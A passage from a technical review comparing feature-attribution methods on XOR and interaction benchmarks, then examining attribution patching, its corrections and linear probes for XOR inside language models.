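Their remedy, PatternLocal, starts from local linear weights, such as LIME's. It replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the linear surrogate's output, computed from training data weighted by closeness to the input. According to Gjølbye and colleagues, this turns the weights in the example into multiples of (−1, 1, 0), but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. If all three hidden quantities have a standard deviation of 1 and the neighbourhood is a Gaussian of width 1, the result is proportional to (−1, 1, 1). In a very narrow neighbourhood, it is proportional to the original weights.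 The correction therefore needs a wide neighbourhood. Even a perfect correction returns the running example's gradient, which does not reveal the interaction.

PatternLocal had the lowest errors on the XOR images with both independent and blurred noise. The researchers then kept the XOR rule and the strength of the figures fixed while gradually replacing independent noise with blurred noise. The other methods' errors grew, while PatternLocal's stayed stable. Since only the background changed, correlated pixels caused this growth, not XOR.

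The comparison favours PatternLocal in one respect, because it had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and the plain gradient had none. The researchers chose the settings that brought each method's explanations closest to the correct answer on validation images. Someone explaining a real classifier has no correct answer to tune against.

### Which features does the output depend on?

Responsibility counts changes that could flip the output. An alternative is to find which features are enough to determine the output. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2024) uses this definition for data built from an AND gate, an OR gate, an XOR gate and a group of irrelevant inputs. A further AND, OR or XOR gate combines the results of the three gates into the final output. For each data point, the correct answer is any smallest set of features that determines the final output.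 One false input is enough to make an AND gate false, but determining the result of a two-input XOR gate always requires both inputs.

The definitions give different answers for (x1 XOR x2) AND (x3 XOR x4). The table uses the 0/1 coding, and its Shapley values assume balanced, independent data.

| Input | Output | Single changes that flip the output | Responsibility | Smallest sufficient set | Shapley values |
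|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | any of the four | 1, 1, 1, 1 | all four | 3/16 each |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | x3 or x4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | x3 and x4 | 1/16, 1/16, −3/16, −3/16 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | none | ½ each | x1 and x2, or x3 and x4 | −1/16 each |

At (0, 0, 0, 0), both XORs are false, so no single change can make the output true. An explanation that gives all four features zero is correct if it is meant to show which single changes flip the output. If it is meant to show responsibility, all four features deserve equal credit, and if it is meant to show sufficiency, one pair is enough. The polynomial (x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2)(x3 + x4 − 2·x3·x4) computes this rule, and its gradient is nonzero for exactly the features in the third column. The gradient is therefore always correct by the single-change definition, but it is wrong by the other two for the quarter of inputs where both XORs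 are false.

At (1, 0, 0, 0), the Shapley values rank the two correct features highest, so they would score perfectly on a test of the top two features. But a quarter of their total magnitude falls on x1 and x2, which have no responsibility. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the responsibilities is about 0.1, similar to the average error of integrated gradients in the tests above.

For a single two-feature XOR, the definitions all select both features. An explanation can therefore pass without reporting that the features interact.

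Schwenke and Atzmueller tested twelve methods on two types of network, mainly using networks with 100% accuracy on held-out data. They checked whether each method ranked any feature in a smallest sufficient set below an irrelevant feature. Every method did this for some inputs.

They also masked low-ranked features and trained new networks on the rest. These networks often did better than the remaining features should have allowed. Suppose a method always masks x1 in one class and x2 in the other. A new network can then tell the classes apart by which feature is masked, even if the remaining value is uninformative. This leakage was most consistent when XOR combined the gates and the inputs had four possible values. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP rarely showed it on the simpler datasets. A test that retrains on masked data can therefore overestimate the quality of an explanation,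 because the new network can learn from errors in the ranking.

### The sign of an XOR feature

Some researchers judge explanations by whether each feature counts for or against the output. Liu, Zeng and Gifford (2019), in *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks*, generated 100,000 DNA sequences containing combinations of three short patterns. A sequence was positive if it contained CAGGTC and exactly one of GCTCAT and CGCTTG. They added 20,000 random sequences to the negative class and trained a convolutional network, which ranked a random positive sequence above a random negative one 98.5% of the time.

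Liu and colleagues then explained a negative sequence that contained all three patterns. DeepLIFT gave each pattern a positive score, while the plain gradient and the gradient times the input gave each a negative score. They conclude that these methods fail to distinguish XOR from AND, and they consider the negative score for CAGGTC wrong because every positive sequence contains this pattern.

Whether the signs are wrong depends on what the scores should measure. The rule is c·(a + b − 2ab), where a, b and c are 1 when GCTCAT, CGCTTG and CAGGTC are present and 0 otherwise. If the scores measure the effect of removing one pattern when all three are present, GCTCAT and CGCTTG should both have negative scores, because removing either makes the output positive. CAGGTC should have a score of zero, because removing it changes nothing. Shapley values with "no patterns present" as the baseline are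 −1/6 for each XOR pattern and +1/3 for CAGGTC, which agrees with the researchers' view of CAGGTC. The two XOR patterns play identical roles, so their scores should have the same sign by either standard, but equal signs don't show that the rule is XOR.

In an earlier experiment, Finnegan and Song (2017), in *Maximum entropy methods for extracting the learned features of deep neural networks*, trained 30 networks with the same architecture to classify the 16 possible pairs of DNA letters. A pair belongs to class 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: the first letter is A or T, or the second letter is G. All 30 networks classified every pair correctly, but for the pairs AA and GG, the sign of a letter's score differed between networks, both for DeepLIFT and for a gradient-based method.

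All 30 networks made the same decisions, so the decisions cannot explain these differences. The gradient-based method estimates the effect of replacing the numbers that encode a letter with zeros. No letter is encoded as all zeros, so networks that classify all 16 pairs correctly can still respond differently to this replacement.

Both papers propose alternatives that return more than one score per feature. Finnegan and Song sample other inputs that produce similar activity in the network's last layer before the output. For the input AA, they mostly found pairs with A or T in the first position and any letter except G in the second, which is the half of the XOR rule that applies to AA. Liu and colleagues start from ten random points and search for activity inside the network that maximises the class score. The detectors for GCTCAT and CGCTTG tended to have opposite signs in each result, and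 the signs varied between results, which revealed that the two patterns interact.

### How much credit should each factor get?

With numerical features, a benchmark also has to decide how to divide a product's value among its features. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?*, avoid this decision. They generated 2,000 formulae, each a sum of terms that depend on one or more features. If a term depends on both x1 and x2, they add the explanation's contributions for these features and compare the total with the term's value. If the product of x1 and x2 is 1, the divisions (½, ½), (1, 0) and (3, −2) therefore all get a perfect score.

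SHAP came closest to the correct answer among the five methods the researchers tested, which included LIME but no gradient methods. All five did worse on formulae with more features, more interactions and higher-order interactions. But the scoring rule favours Shapley values. If a group of features shares no terms with other features, the group's exact Shapley values sum to the combined value of its terms minus the average of that value, and the researchers add the average back. Exact Shapley values would therefore have no error, so SHAP's remaining error presumably comes from estimating them.

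The same scoring rule penalises an accurate tangent. At (1, 1), the tangent to x1·x2 has weights (1, 1). Multiplying each weight by its feature's value, as Carmichael and Scheirer do for LIME, gives a total of 2, although x1·x2 equals 1 at that point.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) include a task in which a 0/1 switch selects the weight of a continuous feature. They tested the methods on networks whose weights they had set by hand to compute the rule exactly, and on networks trained on the same data. The table shows the mean squared error of the attributions.

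| Method | Handmade network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME, without a penalty | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 |

The zero errors show that the benchmark gives the switch no credit, even though changing the switch can change the output. Input times gradient gives the continuous feature its current weight times its value, which is the whole output. The integrated gradients attributions must sum to the output, so nothing remains for the switch.

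If the switch selects a weight of −1 or 1, the task is the running example with x2 rewritten as 0 or 1. When x1 is 1 and the switch is on, the benchmark assigns 1 to x1 and 0 to the switch. Shapley values with both baselines at 0 assign 0 to x1 and 1 to the switch, because x1 lowers the output by 1 when the switch is off and raises it by 1 when the switch is on, so its average contribution is zero. The Shapley values are calculated correctly, and the error here reflects a disagreement about how to divide the credit.

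Lee and colleagues also offer networks for any formula made from AND, OR and NOT, including XOR. They provide correct attributions for pure AND and pure OR but not for general formulae.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, uses products directly. The data have 20 features, and the class is the largest of three scores after adding noise:

x0·x1 + x2, x3·x4 + x5, x0·x3 + x1·x4.

The remaining 14 features are irrelevant. The correct answer is each feature's value times the gradient of the true score, ignoring signs. Katakam's own method multiplies the gradient by a matrix that emphasises directions in which the network's gradients are large across the training data. Its rank correlation with the correct answer was 0.53, compared with 0.47 for SHAP, 0.43 for both integrated gradients and input times gradient, and 0.23 for LIME. On a linear task, LIME's correlation was 0.70, and it gave 17% of its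 total attribution to irrelevant features, compared with 63% on the task with products.

This definition of the correct answer counts a product once for each factor. If x0 = x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.75, the correct values for the first score are 1, 1 and 0.75, so x2 ranks last. With independent features that average zero, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, so x2 ranks first. Both lists describe the same formula without estimation error. Katakam's method is also a variant of input times gradient, so it resembles the formula that defines the correct answer.

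### How the ranking depends on the correct answer

The table compares integrated gradients and Shapley values in three of these benchmarks. Neither is better in all of them:

| Benchmark | Correct answer | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues, ten variables with NOT and XOR | responsibility | distance 0.105 | distance 0.269 | integrated gradients |
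| Lee and colleagues, handmade network | all credit to the continuous feature | error 0.000 | error 0.073 | integrated gradients |
| Lee and colleagues, trained network | all credit to the continuous feature | error 0.084 | error 0.074 | no clear difference |
| Katakam, products | input times gradient of the true score | correlation 0.43 | correlation 0.47 | Shapley values |

For the trained networks of Lee and colleagues, the difference of 0.010 is much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, about 0.07. The benchmarks also differ in their data, networks and ways of estimating Shapley values, as well as in the correct answer, and any of these differences could explain the changes in the methods' ranking.

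The scoring method can reverse a ranking even when the data, the networks and the correct answer stay the same. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested explanations of a network that classifies brain scans by the shape of artificial lesions, a task without an XOR rule. Integrated gradients came closer to the true lesions when they scored the whole explanation, with a distance of 0.101 compared with 0.166 for PatternLocal. PatternLocal came closer when they scored only the most strongly highlighted areas, with a distance of 0.102 compared with 0.166 for integrated gradients.

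If someone wants to know which change would flip the decision, the correct answer is the decisive features. If they want to divide the output fairly between features with identical roles, it is equal credit. If they want to know the rule, the explanation must name the pair and report that its members interact. None of the numerical scores above tests whether an explanation does this. Even exact Shapley values would fail a benchmark that did, because, as shown earlier, they are the same at (1, 1) for x1·x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 when the data are balanced.

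## Do the same limits apply to linear methods inside language models?

A language model predicts the next word using many internal components, including attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, and neurons, which apply a non-linear function to a weighted sum. Each component outputs an activation, a number or list of numbers that later components use. To find which components cause a behaviour, researchers can treat the activations as features and compute a gradient with respect to them.

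### Patching one component

*Activation patching* measures a component's effect by experiment. The researcher takes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:", and runs the model on the first prompt, but replaces the component's activation with its value from the second and lets the later components recompute. The component's effect is the resulting change in the output, such as the change in the log-probability of "Spain".

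Each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed as a faster substitute, estimates the effect as

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a,

where a and a′ are the activations on the first and second prompt, L is the output measure, and the gradient is taken at a. Two ordinary runs and one gradient computation give the estimates for all components. The formula is the first-order Taylor approximation applied to an activation instead of an input feature.

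To see the errors of attribution patching, suppose two activations, a1 and a2, are both 1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second. The table compares its estimate and two refinements with the true effect. The second-order estimate adds half the component's own second derivative times the squared change. The path average applies integrated gradients between a and a′.

| What changes | Output | True effect | Attribution patching | Second-order estimate | Path average |
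|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 alone | a1·a2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| a1 alone | tanh(10·a1·a2) | −2 | almost 0 | almost 0 | −2 |
| an earlier component h, with a1 = a2 = h | a1·a2 = h² | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 and a2 together, adding the separate estimates | a1·a2 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

When the tanh saturates, neither the gradient nor the second derivative shows the effect. When h feeds both factors, their interaction makes the estimate for a single component wrong. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention, which multiplies a "query" by a "key". An input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the change once through each factor.

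In the last row, better estimates do not help, because even exact activation patching gives −2 for each component alone. One has to patch both together to see that the effects cancel.

### The two corrections in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for false negatives, components with a large true effect but a small estimated effect, and found two causes.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head multiplies queries by keys to get scores, which a softmax turns into weights. If only one key varies, its weight is a logistic function of its score, which saturates like tanh. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. The gradient at the starting point gives little indication of this later rise.

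Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Estimating the indirect effect as −9.9 is an error of 10%, but it makes the estimated total 0.1, ten times too small. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the gradient computation once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Two of the neurons whose ranking GradDrop improved most had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, against a median of 0.77. These high ratios fit the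 cancellation explanation. A third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

The researchers measured the benefit by counting the model runs needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects, checking components in order of estimated effect. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives they tested, and the corrections improved it further. For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, most of the gain came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt. For neurons in that setting, they recommend attribution patching without either correction.

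They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to estimate what the method may still miss. This assumes that effects roughly add up. If a subset includes each component with probability p, the expected estimate for a1 or a2 in the product is −2 + 4p instead of −2, so at p = ½ both would seem to have no effect.

### How large are the errors?

Kramár and colleagues compared rankings, not the sizes of the estimates. An earlier study, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), compared sizes and found a weak relationship with activation patching (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, and the paper concludes from this that attribution patching overestimates effects about twofold. But with an R² of 0.27, an ordinary regression line has a slope of about 0.52 even if both sets of scores have the same spread, so the slope alone does not establish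 a general overestimate.

In later measurements, the agreement between attribution patching and activation patching varied greatly between models and components. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-2 Large on sentences such as "Michael and Jessica went to the bar, and Michael gave a drink to", where the model should name Jessica. For the outputs of whole neuron layers, the correlation between the two was 0.006. The paper's own method, which holds attention weights and normalisation factors constant when computing the gradient, had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studied two models that control robots from written instructions, and found that attribution patching closely tracked activation patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5.

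In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error of attribution patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching.

They trace most of the error to the second-order Taylor term, ½·δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the activation. The curvature comes mainly from the network after the patched component. This downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own non-linear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

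Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors also follow patterns. In a GPT-2 test, four components accounted for 80% of the error. On a single prompt, many errors had the same sign, so they measured a sample of components exactly and shifted the other estimates by the median error. In one model, this left 17–26% less error than spending the same computing time on checking the largest estimates. The errors also recurred across prompts, so corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75–79% of the error in estimates of average effects on factual questions.

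### Averaging gradients along the patch

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching based on integrated gradients. It scores the connections between components using gradients at several points between the two prompts. It uses several points because the ordinary estimate is unreliable where the gradient is close to zero, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

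Like integrated gradients on inputs, the method needs many points when the output is steep. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the gradient at the midpoint of each step because the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps. With endpoints, the error shrinks only in proportion to the number of steps. A single midpoint can be enough if the curve is gentle. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that midpoint gradients came close to the true patching effect in its test. But for the tanh in the table above, a single midpoint gives −20 instead of −2.

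Zhang and Wang tested GPT-2 on the task of naming the recipient. A ten-step path average reduced the error from 18.1% to 3.3%. Their second-order correction reduced it to 12.0% in one step and to 3.0% when they split the patch into five parts. For Pythia-410M on the same task, the one-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the patch was too large for a quadratic approximation.

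Neither method helped much with factual questions in Pythia-410M, where the error fell only from 69% to 64%. An exact path average equals the effect of the patch by completeness, so the remaining error must come from using too few steps or from some other difference between the measurements. The two methods left almost the same error, which makes it less likely that too few steps were the cause.

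Researchers also judge the estimates by the circuits they select, which are small sets of connections that should reproduce a behaviour on their own. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) scores how much of the behaviour remains as the circuit's size varies. Path averages that interpolate the model's inputs scored higher than ordinary attribution patching in all eleven combinations of model and task, averaging 1.56 compared with 0.93. *EAP-GP* (2025) adjusts the path to avoid saturated regions. On a task about countries and capitals, with 99.2% of the connections removed, its circuits scored 83% for faithfulness, compared with 75% for the straight path and 44% for the plain gradient. On the task of naming the recipient, the methods differed by only a few percentage points.

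### Should the estimate match a single patch?

Edin and colleagues question whether the effect of patching one component is the right target. Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions that carry the same information. Removing either position's score makes the softmax move its weight to the other position, so the output stays the same. The output changes only if both scores are removed. The two positions act like the inputs of an OR gate, so activation patching correctly measures no effect for either one alone, although together they determine the output.

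Their method, GIM, changes the gradient computation to approximate the effect of removing several components at once. It flattens the softmax, holds normalisation factors constant and halves the gradient of products. GIM had the highest average score on *MIB*, 2.13. But when Zhang and Wang compared its estimates with the effects of patching single components, its error was significantly larger than that of ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Both results make sense because GIM estimates the joint effect of several components, while Zhang and Wang measured the effect of each component separately.

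Halving the gradient corrects the estimate in the query–key example from 360 to 180, because the input changes to 0. But it doesn't work for every change. If h goes from 1 to −1 in h², the halved estimate is −2, while the true effect is 0. Edin and colleagues call the rule an oversimplification because a component may contribute more to one factor than to the other.

### Reading XOR with a linear probe

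A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property of the input. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, tested whether such probes can detect XOR. Each input was a statement about a city, with or without "not", and with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. Probes trained on activations from the middle of the language model LLaMA-2-13B detected almost perfectly whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. Marks had expected to refute this result, because the model has no obvious use for that combination.

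A probe that could use only the two conditions would fail, for the reason given in the impossibility proof. But this probe uses 5,120 activations, which the network has already computed with non-linear functions. Let a and b be the two conditions, coded as 0 or 1, and let f be an activation that depends on both. On the four combinations, f can be written as

f = w0 + w1·a + w2·b + m·a·b,

where m is its mixed difference. If m is not zero, one can solve for a·b, which is then a weighted sum of f, a and b plus a constant. A probe that can read a and b can therefore also read a + b − 2·a·b, which is XOR. If m is zero for every activation, it is zero for every weighted sum of them, and no linear probe can reproduce XOR. The network has thus supplied the product feature that Freedman had to add by hand.

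The signal in f must also be strong, because the formula gives f a weight of −2/m and the probe multiplies any noise in f by that weight. With m = 0.01, the weight is −200.

### Does the model use the XOR?

Models may compute XOR because it is useful. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth, so combining "not" with other features would help a model track truth. The model might compute many such combinations and use only a few. XOR may instead be a by-product of other computation. For example, if two features compete for the same attention heads, the model will represent one slightly differently when the other is present, and this difference gives some activations a nonzero m.

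Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights to test whether an arbitrary non-linear network would be enough for probes to detect XOR. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but for XOR they did no better than 75%, which a probe can reach by computing OR. This suggests that probes' success on the trained model isn't pure chance, but it could still be a by-product of what the model has learned. Marks thought probes most likely combine many weak signals from features the model computes for other purposes.

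The replications in the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* had mixed results. One commenter tested another model on product reviews, and probe accuracy was above 90% for the separate features but at most 75% for their XOR. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, probes exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer at one stage of training. In random artificial networks, XOR was readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature.

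*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) provides further evidence that XOR can be a by-product. Newgas trained small networks to compute AND for every pair among 100 inputs, of which only a few were active at a time. For any pair, the neurons fell into four classes by how they responded to the two inputs. Weighted sums of these classes could approximate any yes/no function of the pair, including XOR, which the networks had not been trained to compute. The pattern was similar when the first layer kept its random starting weights.

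Newgas's networks may also explain a puzzle that Marks raised. If a probe learns to detect a from examples in which b is always 0, a and XOR are identical in its training data but opposite when b is 1. If the model represented both equally strongly, the probe would be right only half the time on examples where b is 1, yet probes often do much better. In Newgas's calculation, reading XOR requires weights of up to 13.3 on a class of neurons, compared with 4 for a single input. Training usually penalises large weights, which favours the single input. In LLaMA, too, the XOR direction accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than the directions for "Alice" or "not".

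These experiments only read the activations, so they cannot show whether the model uses the XOR. One could test this by changing the activations along the XOR direction and measuring the effect on the output, as in activation patching. The result would need careful interpretation, because changing a·b while keeping a and b fixed creates a combination that no input can produce.
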